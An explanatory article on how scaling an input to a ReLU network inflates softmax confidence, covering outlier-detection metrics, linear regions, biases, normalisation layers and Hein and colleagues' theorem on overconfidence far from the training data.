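# Positive homogeneity of ReLU networks: why scaling an input can inflate confidence, and what that means for outlier detection

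## How a classifier's confidence is used to spot outliers

A neural-network classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them fits. A network trained on handwritten digits, for example, will label a photograph of a shoe as a digit. Outlier detection is the task of catching such inputs before anyone acts on the label. An outlier here is an input that does not come from the distribution behind the training data, and papers often call it an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are neighbouring fields with nearly the same task. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, find that these fields have so much in common that their names have become interchangeable.

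The simplest outlier detector is the classifier itself. It computes a probability for every class, and if even the highest is low, the input may be an outlier. Researchers disagree about how reliable this signal is for inputs unlike the training data. Their disagreement centers on positive homogeneity, a property that many networks have exactly or nearly, which means that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

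### From an input to the logits

The network receives an input as a list of numbers, written x. For an image, these are the pixel brightnesses. A toy example has the input x = (1, 2) and a network with three classes and one hidden layer, which is a layer of units between the input and the output.

Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a learned constant, its weight, and adds up the products. It then adds one more learned constant, the bias, which is the same whatever the input. Suppose the three hidden units have weights (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and biases −1, 0 and 0. The first unit computes 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, the second 1 − 2 = −1, the third −1 + 2 = 1. (The bias is the one ingredient here that would not grow if the input grew.)

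The next step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, t). It keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so (2, −1, 1) becomes (2, 0, 1). Without a step like this, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The graph of ReLU bends at zero and is straight everywhere else. Leaky ReLU, a common variant, shrinks negative numbers by a constant factor instead of replacing them with zero.

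Real networks repeat this many times over. In the notation of Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, layer k computes

$$f^{(k)}(x) = W^{(k)} g^{(k-1)}(x) + b^{(k)}, \qquad g^{(k)}(x) = \max\left(0, f^{(k)}(x)\right),$$

where W holds the weights, b the biases, and the recursion starts from the input itself, g⁽⁰⁾(x) = x. The formula looks as if it covered only the plainest kind of layer, but convolutional layers, the workhorse of image networks, are a special case of it. The term "ReLU network" takes in these, residual layers (which add a layer's input back onto its output) and max or average pooling, so long as the only other nonlinearity is ReLU or leaky ReLU.

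The last hidden layer outputs the features, written z, which are the network's final summary of the input. In the toy network, z = (2, 0, 1). Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, describe the goal of training as arranging the features into clusters, one for each class, that flat boundaries can separate. The hidden layers tend to discard information that does not help to tell the classes apart.

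The output layer then takes one weighted sum of the features for each class, without a ReLU. With weights (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −2) and no biases, the toy features give 2, 1 and 0. These raw class scores, called logits, can be any real number and are not yet probabilities.

### What softmax does to the logits

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

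$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}},$$

for K classes with logits f₁ to f_K. For the logits (2, 1, 0) the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The largest of them, 0.665, is the classifier's confidence.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the largest exponential gives a more revealing form. If class 1 has the highest logit, the confidence is

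$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f_1 - f_2)} + \dots + e^{-(f_1 - f_K)}}.$$

So only the gaps between the top logit and the others matter. Adding 100 to every logit changes nothing. Multiplying every logit by 3 triples every gap, and that changes a great deal:

| Factor | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.367 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 |
| 3 | (6, 3, 0) | 0.950 |
| 10 | (20, 10, 0) | above 0.9999 |

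The first class has the highest probability in every row and the third has the lowest. No row adds information about the input, yet the confidence rises from barely above one third, the level of a random guess among three classes, to nearly 1. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this pattern is general. Multiplying the logits by a growing positive factor keeps the order of the classes and steadily lowers the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the classes. The top class's probability approaches 1 unless two classes tie for first place.

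Engineers use this in temperature scaling, where the temperature is one divided by the factor. They pick a single temperature for the whole network, usually one that makes its probabilities match how often it is right on new labelled data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that modern networks' probabilities had become less accurate even as their classification errors fell, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective correction.

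Multiplying every input's logits by the same positive factor cannot reorder the classes for a given input, but with three or more classes it can reorder the inputs by confidence. An input with logits (10, 9, 0) has a confidence of 0.731, and one with logits (1.5, 0, 0) has 0.691. Tripling both sets of logits raises these to 0.953 and 0.978, so the second input now has the higher confidence. A factor that differs between inputs can change the order far more, since it can raise one input's confidence above all the others. Feeding a ReLU network αx instead of x, with α greater than 1, roughly applies such a factor to that input's logits.

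### Setting a threshold

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used a classifier's confidence to detect outliers. They observed that softmax probabilities are poor estimates of the chance of being right, because the exponential function magnifies small differences between logits. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But it tended to give ordinary inputs even higher confidence, so a user can choose a threshold and flag any input whose confidence falls below it.

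An outlier score is any number computed for an input and compared with a threshold in this way. By convention, a higher score means "more outlying", so the baseline score is negative confidence. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) uses this score as the reference point for detecting outliers among photographs of plants.

Changing the threshold trades missed outliers against false alarms, so it is hard to compare detectors at any single threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore reported the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots this trade-off for every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more outlying score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

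A second common measure fixes the threshold at a level a user might choose. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) sets it so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass as ordinary, then reports the share of outliers that also pass. This share is called the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95. "Positive" here means "ordinary", so a false positive is an outlier that passes as ordinary. Some papers reverse the labels. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests whole batches of inputs, allows 5% of ordinary batches to raise an alarm and reports the share of outlying batches caught. This is the same operating point, but the measure counts outliers caught instead of outliers missed.

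In a small example, a classifier's confidence on twenty ordinary inputs is 0.98 for fourteen, 0.85 for five and 0.55 for one. Its confidence on four outliers is 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.80 lets through nineteen of the twenty ordinary inputs, which is 95%, and one of the four outliers, so the FPR95 is 25%. The AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one outlier and one ordinary input, in which the outlier has the lower confidence. The outlier at 0.40 is below all 20 ordinary inputs, those at 0.60 and 0.70 are below 19 each, and the one at 0.90 is below 14. That makes 72 of the 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 90%.

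Now suppose that something inflates the second outlier's confidence from 0.60 to 0.99, so that it outranks every ordinary input. The number of correctly ordered pairs drops to 53, the AUROC drops to 66%, and the FPR95 doubles to 50%. Both measures depend only on how confidence ranks the inputs, so a detector can still work when average confidence on noise is 91%. In that test, the AUROC was still 90%.

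### How well the baseline does

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline did well on images. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it distinguished those photographs from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the AUROC was 91%. For the digit classifier, it was 99% against one kind of random noise but only 85% against letters in printed typefaces. The baseline also detected speech with added background noise, with an AUROC of 98% to 100%.

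Results on text were more uneven. The AUROC was 75% for newsgroup posts on subjects left out of training. It was only 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper prose and tested with words from weblogs as outliers, and the tagger's average confidence on those words was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data, so this is a hard case rather than a typical one. Their image classifiers used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the image results are not direct evidence about ReLU networks.

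A detector with an AUROC above 90% can still miss many outliers. Liang and colleagues tested the baseline on a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. With crops of Tiny-ImageNet photographs as the outliers, its AUROC was 95.3%, but 34.7% of the outliers passed at the 95% setting. Their own method, ODIN, combines a high temperature with a small change to the input and reduced that share to 4.3%.

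The baseline, plain confidence, can still compete with ODIN. In a comparison over four sets of outlying images, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 90.7% and an FPR95 of 31.7% for plain confidence, against an FPR95 of 57.6% for ODIN. The original ODIN paper used different outliers, and Liang and colleagues tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each outlier set, which a user facing unknown outliers cannot do. *VOLTA* (2026) still uses the baseline as a reference point, but cites earlier findings that confidence performs poorly on large-scale tasks and that the largest raw logit does better there.

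### Two reasons for being unsure

A classifier's confidence can be low for two different reasons. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a classifier trained on cows and camels. It may have low confidence on a photograph of one of these animals that is too blurry to tell which, or on a photograph of a screwdriver. The uncertainty about the blurry photograph is called aleatoric and arises because the classes overlap. The uncertainty about the screwdriver is called epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, because the input is unfamiliar. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys attempts to make the distinction precise.

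More training data of the same sort reduces epistemic uncertainty but not the uncertainty that comes from overlapping classes. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that this distinction is less clear than it looks, since measuring something extra about each input may separate the classes. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent work that doubts whether the two kinds of uncertainty separate cleanly in large networks.

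Confidence is a single number, so it cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from an outlier. A digit classifier might give 0.5 to a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, and also to a picture of a shirt. Heavy overlap between classes therefore hurts the detector even if it treats every outlier sensibly. Many ordinary inputs get low confidence, so the threshold must be lowered to keep 95% of ordinary inputs, and more outliers pass. This probably partly explains why the share of Tiny-ImageNet crops that passed Liang and colleagues' DenseNet rose from 34.7% when it was trained on CIFAR-10 to 67.8% when it was trained on CIFAR-100. Its error rate on ordinary test images was 5% for CIFAR-10 and 22% for CIFAR-100. Having a hundred classes instead of ten changes other things too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap.

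Training also affects the two kinds of doubt differently. If the training set contains ambiguous digits, some labelled 1 and some labelled 7, the network lowers its loss by dividing the probability between them. The training set contains no shirts, so low confidence on shirts never lowers the loss. Many researchers have concluded that softmax confidence can reflect overlap between classes but not unfamiliarity, and Pearce and colleagues collected a page of quotations to that effect. They also pointed out that a detector that cannot register unfamiliarity should score an AUROC of 50%, yet published results for plain confidence on standard tests range from about 75% to 99%.

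Hein and colleagues argue that ReLU classifiers are inevitably confident far from their training data, because multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the classifier's confidence arbitrarily close to 1. Pearce and colleagues accept the proof but argue that the outliers found in practice in image, text or audio classification are not scaled-up inputs of this kind.

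## When scaling the input scales the output

In symbols, a function f is positively homogeneous if

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha > 0.$$

*Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Heckel and Krahmer, 2023) also allows α = 0, which adds only the requirement that f(0) = 0. Every continuous function that satisfies the equation for α > 0 already meets this requirement.

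Linear functions are positively homogeneous, but they also satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and f(cx) = cf(x) even when c is negative. ReLU has neither of these additional properties. ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1 while ReLU(0) is 0, and multiplying the input 3 by −1 changes the output from 3 to 0 instead of −3.

### Layer by layer

ReLU satisfies the definition above. If t is positive, so is αt, and max(0, αt) = αt = α max(0, t). If t is zero or negative, so is αt, and max(0, αt) and α max(0, t) are both zero. Leaky ReLU also satisfies the definition, because multiplying t by a positive factor doesn't change its sign, which determines which of the two slopes applies.

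The other layers of a ReLU network are positively homogeneous too, as long as they have no biases. A dense layer computes Wx, and W(αx) = αWx. Convolution and average pooling also compute weighted sums, so they scale the same way. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each small patch, and multiplying every number in the patch by a positive α multiplies the largest by α. A negative factor would turn the largest number into the smallest. A residual layer turns h into h + F(h), and if F scales with its input, αh becomes αh + αF(h) = α(h + F(h)).

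Each layer therefore receives α times its old input and outputs α times its old output, so the logits also scale by α, however deep the network is. The three-class toy network used earlier had only one nonzero bias, the −1 in the first hidden unit. With that bias, x = (1, 2) gives the logits (2, 1, 0), but the doubled input (2, 4) gives (5, 2, 1) rather than (4, 2, 0). Without the bias, the same two inputs give (3, 1, 1) and (6, 2, 2).

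For a bias-free classifier, multiplying an input by α > 1 therefore has the same effect as dividing the softmax temperature by α. The predicted class stays the same and the confidence rises.

Most classifiers have biases, but some image denoisers don't. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) reports that removing every additive constant let denoising networks handle noise levels they weren't trained on. In *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, Markou (2026) checked the scaling on a trained network of 0.82 million parameters. The relative error between f(αx) and αf(x) was exactly zero when α was a power of two, because computers multiply by powers of two without rounding, and below 0.0001 for factors such as 1.3 and 3.7. A single layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, raises the error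 to about 0.9. An output that stayed the same while the input grew eightfold would have an error of 0.875. Markou tested only one trained network and advises checking each network separately.

Exact scaling also depends on the activation function. Bamberger and colleagues prove that a continuous activation makes every bias-free network positively homogeneous only if it has the form p·ReLU(t) + q·ReLU(−t) for constants p and q. The graph of such a function is two straight pieces that meet at the origin. With any curved activation, at least some bias-free networks are not positively homogeneous.

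### Size and direction

Any nonzero input x is its length ‖x‖ times the vector x/‖x‖, which has length 1 and points the same way. Taking α = ‖x‖ in the definition gives

$$f(x) = \|x\| \, f\!\left(\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right).$$

The values of f on inputs of length 1 therefore determine f everywhere. The direction of x determines the order of the logits, and so the predicted class, while its length only multiplies the gaps between the logits.

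If a pixel value of zero means black, the direction of an image vector is the image's pattern of relative brightness, and the vector's length measures overall brightness. A bias-free network assigns a dim copy of an image to the same class as the original, but with less confidence. In the bias-free toy network, x = (1, 2) gets a confidence of 0.787, and (0.1, 0.2) gets 0.379.

Confidence thus depends on both how strongly the input's direction favours one class and how long the input is. Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 0.2 in one direction and 1 in another, both at length 1. An input of length 50 in the first direction has a gap of 10, and an input of length 5 in the second has a gap of 5. The longer input gets higher confidence even though its direction favours one class less strongly.

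The same identity holds for the last step of most classifiers. If the output layer has no biases, the logits are the feature norm ‖z‖ times the logits of z/‖z‖. Biases in the hidden layers affect how z depends on x, but not how the logits depend on z.

### What biases change

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − 1) and ReLU(x₂ + 1), which serve directly as the logits of class 1 and class 2. The input is x = (2, 1), scaled by α to (2α, α). Once α is at least ½, both units are active, and the first logit minus the second is

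$$(2\alpha - 1) - (\alpha + 1) = \alpha - 2.$$

Deleting the two biases leaves the logits 2α and α, with a gap of α.

| α | Logits with biases | Class and confidence | Logits without biases | Class and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 1.5) | class 2, 0.818 | (1, 0.5) | class 1, 0.622 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | class 2, 0.731 | (2, 1) | class 1, 0.731 |
| 2 | (3, 3) | tie, 0.5 | (4, 2) | class 1, 0.881 |
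| 3 | (5, 4) | class 1, 0.731 | (6, 3) | class 1, 0.953 |
| 10 | (19, 11) | class 1, 0.9997 | (20, 10) | class 1, above 0.9999 |

With biases, magnifying the input to this network first lowers its confidence, then changes the predicted class, and then raises its confidence. A user who tested it at α = 2 would conclude that magnifying an input lowers confidence. Without biases, confidence rises from the start and the class never changes.

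An exact identity links the two networks. For a single layer, ReLU(αWx + b) = α ReLU(Wx + b/α), and the next layer repeats the pattern. Writing f(x; b) for the output of a ReLU network whose biases are b, and carrying the factor through every layer, gives

$$f(\alpha x;\, b) = \alpha\, f(x;\, b/\alpha).$$

Multiplying the input by α has the same effect as dividing every bias by α and then multiplying the logits by α. As α grows, the divided biases approach zero, so f(αx; b)/α approaches f(x; 0). Far enough along a ray from the origin, the network behaves like one with the original weights and no biases, which was never trained. These two networks can classify even ordinary inputs differently, as they do here with (2, 1), so the class of a scaled input may have little to do with the class of the original.

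A network designed without biases can keep choosing class 2 as the input in this example is scaled up. Bamberger and colleagues prove that two hidden layers without biases are enough to approximate any continuous positively homogeneous function, and that one layer is not enough. In their construction, the first hidden layer computes the input's size s = |x₁| + |x₂|, using the fact that ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) = |t|. The second uses multiples of s where an ordinary network would use constants. For x = (2, 1), s is 3, so s/3 can replace the constant 1 in the example. The new logits, ReLU(x₁ − s/3) and ReLU(x₂ + s/3), are again (1, 2) at α = 1, but at α = 10 they are (10, 20). This network becomes almost certain of class 2, while the one with biases becomes almost certain of class 1. The two networks give the same output on every input of size 3, so they would fit training data of that size equally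 well.

### Linear regions

If one fixes which ReLUs are on, meaning that they pass their incoming number through, the network is a chain of weighted sums and collapses into one. For a single hidden layer with weights W₁ and biases b₁, and an output layer with weights W₂ and biases b₂, the result is

$$f(x) = Vx + a, \qquad V = W_2 \Sigma W_1, \qquad a = W_2 \Sigma b_1 + b_2,$$

where Σ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Hein and colleagues write out the same form for any depth. V is then a longer product of weights and on-off matrices, and a collects every bias after the later layers have acted on it. For leaky ReLU, the zeros become the smaller slope.

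Inputs with the same on-off pattern form a linear region. Each hidden unit restricts the region to one side of a flat boundary, so the region is convex. There are finitely many regions. In the two-unit example, the boundaries x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 divide the plane into four regions. The ray through (2, 1) crosses a boundary once, at α = ½, where the first unit switches on. For larger α, V is the identity matrix and a is (−1, 1).

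In a bias-free network no unit ever switches along a ray, since a positive factor cannot change the sign of its incoming sum. The regions are cones with their tips at the origin, a is zero, and f(αx) = αVx with the same V throughout. With biases, a first-layer unit with incoming sum αw·x + b switches at α = −b/(w·x), if that number is positive. Deeper units may switch several times, because their incoming sums bend whenever an earlier unit switches. But Hein and colleagues show that every ray eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on,

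$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha Vx + a,$$

so the first term keeps growing while a stays fixed. Their theorem about confidence far from the training data rests on this step.

A ReLU network may become linear along a ray only at a very large distance from the origin. If a first-layer unit has a large bias and its weights are almost perpendicular to x, w·x is close to zero and the unit switches very late. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies how soon trained networks become nearly linear. Its theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised limit in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitesimal steps. If such a network is trained with squared error, its slope along any ray from the origin converges as the distance t grows, and t of order 1/ε is enough to bring the slope within ε of its final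 value.

Ordinary networks of finite width become nearly linear quickly outside the training range. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions of fully connected networks along rays outside that range, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variance. This held across depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. It explains why the networks could extend linear functions beyond the data but usually failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. The tests used regression on simple synthetic functions, so they do not show how much a photograph's pixel values must be scaled up before an image classifier reaches its final linear region.

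### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each unit's output, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of inputs. At test time the network uses stored values, so batch normalisation becomes a fixed affine map that can be folded into the weights and biases of a neighbouring layer. A ReLU network with batch normalisation therefore stays piecewise affine at test time. But the subtracted mean and added offset usually give it biases, even if its convolutions have none. Markou kept his denoiser exactly homogeneous by dropping the mean and offset and only dividing by a stored standard deviation.

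Standardising the input has a similar effect. Most image pipelines replace the raw pixels x with (x − μ)/s, where μ is the average over the training set and s is the standard deviation. For the raw image, subtracting μ works like a bias in the first layer. If α > 1, multiplying the raw pixels by α brightens the image, while multiplying the standardised pixels by α raises the contrast, because it corresponds to the raw image μ + α(x − μ), in which every pixel moves away from the average. If the network has no other biases, its output scales exactly with the standardised pixels but only approximately with the raw pixels.

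Layer normalisation and RMS normalisation are different, because they compute their statistics from the input at hand every time. Layer normalisation takes the activations h of one layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. RMS normalisation skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\left(h_1^2 + \dots + h_n^2\right)}}.$$

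If h grows by a factor α, so does the denominator, so both operations are scale-invariant except for the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Biases in earlier layers can still make the output depend on α, because they change the direction of h as the input grows.

Either operation, placed just before the output layer, puts a ceiling on the logits. The normalised vector is never longer than √n, where n is the width of the layer, so the gap between two logits cannot exceed √n times the distance between their weight vectors, plus a constant if there are learned offsets. (The learned gain counts as part of the weights.) If G is the largest possible gap and K the number of classes, the confidence can never exceed

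$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-G}}.$$

This ceiling can be very close to 1. For a two-class network with a width of 768, weight vectors a distance of 1 apart and no offsets, G is about 27.7, so confidence could come within about one part in a trillion of 1. A final normalisation layer prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1 as α grows, but an outlier can still get a confidence of 0.9999.

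In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) study infinitely wide, fully connected regression networks trained to convergence, with the output averaged over random initial weights. They prove that without layer normalisation, some training sets make this average grow without limit as the input moves away from the training data. The training sets they construct to show this have inputs that all make acute angles with one another. With a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the average stays within a finite bound for every input, and the bound depends on the training set.

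The bound depends on how training selects the weights. If every path in a fixed network runs through the normalisation, the output is bounded however the network was trained, but the bound could be very large. Ziomek and colleagues also show that, for some networks with layer normalisation, weights that fit the training data equally well can produce arbitrarily large outputs. Their guarantee applies to the weights that gradient descent finds in the infinite-width limit.

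Ziomek and colleagues tested ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. On one-dimensional functions, the predictions of the network without normalisation continued in a straight line beyond the training data, while those of the networks with layer normalisation levelled off, regardless of where the layer was placed. In a harder test, they trained the networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and predicted a structural measurement for larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variance, compared with 31% for the network without it. On proteins within the training size range, the figures were about 60% and 58%. Levelling off happened to suit this task, and they note that a bounded prediction need not be correct. The theorem and these tests concern regression with squared error, so they do not establish how high a classifier's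 confidence can go.

Transformers, the architecture of current language models and many image classifiers, usually normalise the input of every block and normalise once more before the output layer. Each block adds its result to a running sum, so h becomes h + F(norm(h)). Multiplying h by a huge factor leaves the input and output of F at an ordinary size. The scaled h then makes up almost all of the running sum, and the later blocks contribute almost nothing. The final normalisation removes the scaling, so the logits approach a limit instead of growing. Input scaling is barely an issue for language models, because their input is a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be scaled, and the model looks up each token's vector in a fixed table.

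### Other activations

GELU and SiLU, which have replaced ReLU in many transformers, are smooth curves that follow ReLU closely. GELU(t) is t times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and SiLU(t) is t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Neither is positively homogeneous. For example, GELU(1) is 0.841, but GELU(2) is 1.954 rather than the 1.683 that homogeneity would require. But GELU never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.17, and SiLU never by more than about 0.28, so the difference, like a bias, becomes negligible relative to the output as the input is scaled up. Ziomek and colleagues therefore classify both as asymptotically homogeneous, meaning that GELU(αt)/α approaches ReLU(t) as α grows, and likewise for SiLU. Without normalisation layers, a network built from either function scales on large inputs approximately like the ReLU network with the same weights and no biases.

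A GELU network can grow in both directions even though a single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 64 GELU units to compute x² on the interval from −3 to 3. Thirty-four units had positive input weights and thirty had negative ones, so each side had units that grew, and the network's output grew on both sides. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, while the true value at both points is 40,000. Fourteen of the fifteen networks they trained in a wider check also grew on both sides.

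Unlike ReLUs, sigmoid and tanh units saturate, so tanh(αt) approaches 1 or −1 as α grows. If the last hidden layer consists of such units, no logit can exceed the sum of the absolute values of its weights, plus its bias. The output of the sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on the same task levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. They limit their claim about unbounded growth to regression networks without normalisation, partly because softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1. The logits behind the softmax can still grow, however, so the problem remains for outlier detection.

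Gated units, common in recent language models, can grow faster than their input. A gated unit computes two weighted sums u and v of the same input, passes u through an activation and multiplies the result by v. With ReLU as the activation, magnifying the input gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha u)\cdot \alpha v = \alpha^2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(u)\, v,$$

so doubling the input quadruples the output. SiLU gates approach the same behaviour for large α, and two gated layers in a row, without biases or normalisation, would produce a factor of α⁴. A sigmoid gate only opens or closes, so its unit grows at most in proportion to α. Transformers normalise the input to these units, which keeps the extra growth from building up from block to block.

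### Scaling the weights instead of the input

Theorists also call ReLU networks homogeneous in a second sense, which concerns the weights. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) states that in a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by σ multiplies the output by σ to the power L. Each layer contributes one factor of σ. The bias-free toy network has two layers, so doubling all its weights turns the logits (3, 1, 1) into (12, 4, 4), while doubling the input turns them into (6, 2, 2).

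A network's output can scale with its parameters but not with its input. In the example with the units ReLU(x₁ − 1) and ReLU(x₂ + 1), the biases are in the only layer, so doubling every weight and bias doubles both logits for every input. At x = (2, 1), this raises the confidence in class 2 from 0.731 to 0.881, whereas doubling the input produces a tie. Biases in later layers also break the scaling with the parameters, because a bias in a later layer passes through fewer weights and so picks up fewer factors of σ than the input does.

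The theory of margin maximisation depends on this scaling with the weights. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, enlarging the weights lowers the training loss further, so the weights keep growing and only their proportions matter. According to the theory, gradient descent favours proportions that tend to make the margin large. The margin is the smallest gap on the training set between the correct logit and the highest other logit, after dividing out the overall size of the weights. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses homogeneous ReLU networks for its theoretical analysis partly because such results about gradient descent are available for them. The analysis restricts inputs to length 1 or less, so it does not cover inputs scaled up without limit.

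A third kind of rescaling, used in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), multiplies a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant c and divides its outgoing weights by c, which doesn't change the function the network computes. In the last hidden layer, this changes the features but not the logits. Two networks with identical confidence on every input can therefore have different feature norms, and if c differs between units, the input with the larger norm in one network can have the smaller norm in the other.

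## The case that ReLU classifiers are bound to be overconfident far from their data

Hein and colleagues require, at minimum, that a classifier not be confident far from its training data. If a driving or diagnostic system uses low confidence to decide when to hand a case to a person, its confidence has to be low on the difficult cases. Some classifiers provably meet the requirement. Radial basis function networks, for example, give all classes about equal probability far from the data. But ReLU networks provably become confident far from the data in almost every direction. Hein had known this result for a couple of years and assumed that others did too, so he and his colleagues wrote up the proof only after he noticed that it surprised people.

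### Every ray ends in one linear region

The inputs αx, for all α > 0, form a ray that starts at the origin and passes through x. By Lemma 3.1 in the paper, every x has a number β such that αx lies in the same linear region for all α ≥ β.

To prove this, suppose the ray is in a region Q at two factors, α₁ and α₂. Because Q is convex, it contains the whole segment between α₁x and α₂x, so the ray cannot leave Q and come back. With R regions, the ray can therefore change region at most R − 1 times, and after the last change it stays in the same region.

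The proof needs the regions to be convex and finite in number. If there were infinitely many, the ray could keep entering new ones forever, and if they were not convex, it could keep alternating between two of them. A network built from sine waves instead of ReLUs does not divide into finitely many flat pieces, so the lemma does not apply to it.

### Confidence along the ray

In the final region the network equals a single affine function Vx + a. Write v_k for the row of V that belongs to class k, and s_k for the product v_k·x. The logits along the ray are then

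$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k \quad \text{for } \alpha \ge \beta.$$

So each logit changes at a constant rate s_k from a constant starting value a_k. Suppose that one class, k\*, has a higher rate than all the others. Its probability is

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k^*} e^{-\left[\alpha (s_{k^*} - s_l) + a_{k^*} - a_l\right]}}.$$

Every difference s_{k\*} − s_l is positive, so every bracket grows without limit, every exponential shrinks to zero, and the probability tends to 1.

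This is the core of Theorem 3.1, which states that if V has no two identical rows in any linear region, then for almost every x there is a class whose probability at αx tends to 1 as α grows.

For example, suppose a three-class network has rates (0.5, 0.3, −0.2) and constants (−4, 1, 2) along some ray, which enters its final region before α = 10. At α = 10 the logits are (1, 4, 0), and the network predicts class 2 with confidence 0.936. At α = 25 classes 1 and 2 tie at 8.5. At α = 50 the logits are (21, 16, −8), and the network predicts class 1 with confidence 0.993. Class 1 overtakes class 2 because its logit grows fastest, even though its constant is 5 lower. For large enough α, the network always predicts the class that a copy of it without biases would predict for x.

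Hein and colleagues stop at the limit, but the formula also gives a factor that is large enough. Let m be the smallest of the differences s_{k\*} − s_l, let A be the largest of the differences a_l − a_{k\*}, and let K be the number of classes. The confidence is at least 1 − ε whenever α ≥ β and

$$\alpha \ge \frac{A + \ln\frac{K-1}{\varepsilon}}{m}.$$

In the example, m is 0.2 and A is 6, so scaling the input by a factor of 68 guarantees a confidence of 99.9%, though the network actually reaches that confidence at about 60. Because ε appears inside a logarithm, raising the factor by only another 35 guarantees 99.9999%.

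The proof assumes only that the network is piecewise affine with finitely many convex pieces, so it does not depend on depth, accuracy or the amount of training data. Biases can delay the rise in confidence but not prevent it. Hein and colleagues trained all their networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overconfidence. Smaller weights usually mean smaller differences in growth rate, so α must be larger to reach the same confidence, but confidence still approaches 1 as α grows.

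### Identical rows and "almost every"

If two rows of V are identical, the logits of those two classes grow at the same rate along every ray in that region, so the gap between them stays constant. If these are also the two fastest-growing logits, the confidence levels off below 1. With a gap of 1, it levels off at 0.731.

An extreme case is a direction in which every unit of some hidden layer switches off. V is then zero, all its rows are identical, and the logits depend only on the biases of the later layers. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. Enforcing identical rows through training would be one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but they add that nobody knows how to do this. The condition that no rows be identical is also stricter than necessary, because the proof fails only if logits tie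 for the highest rate in the region where the ray ends.

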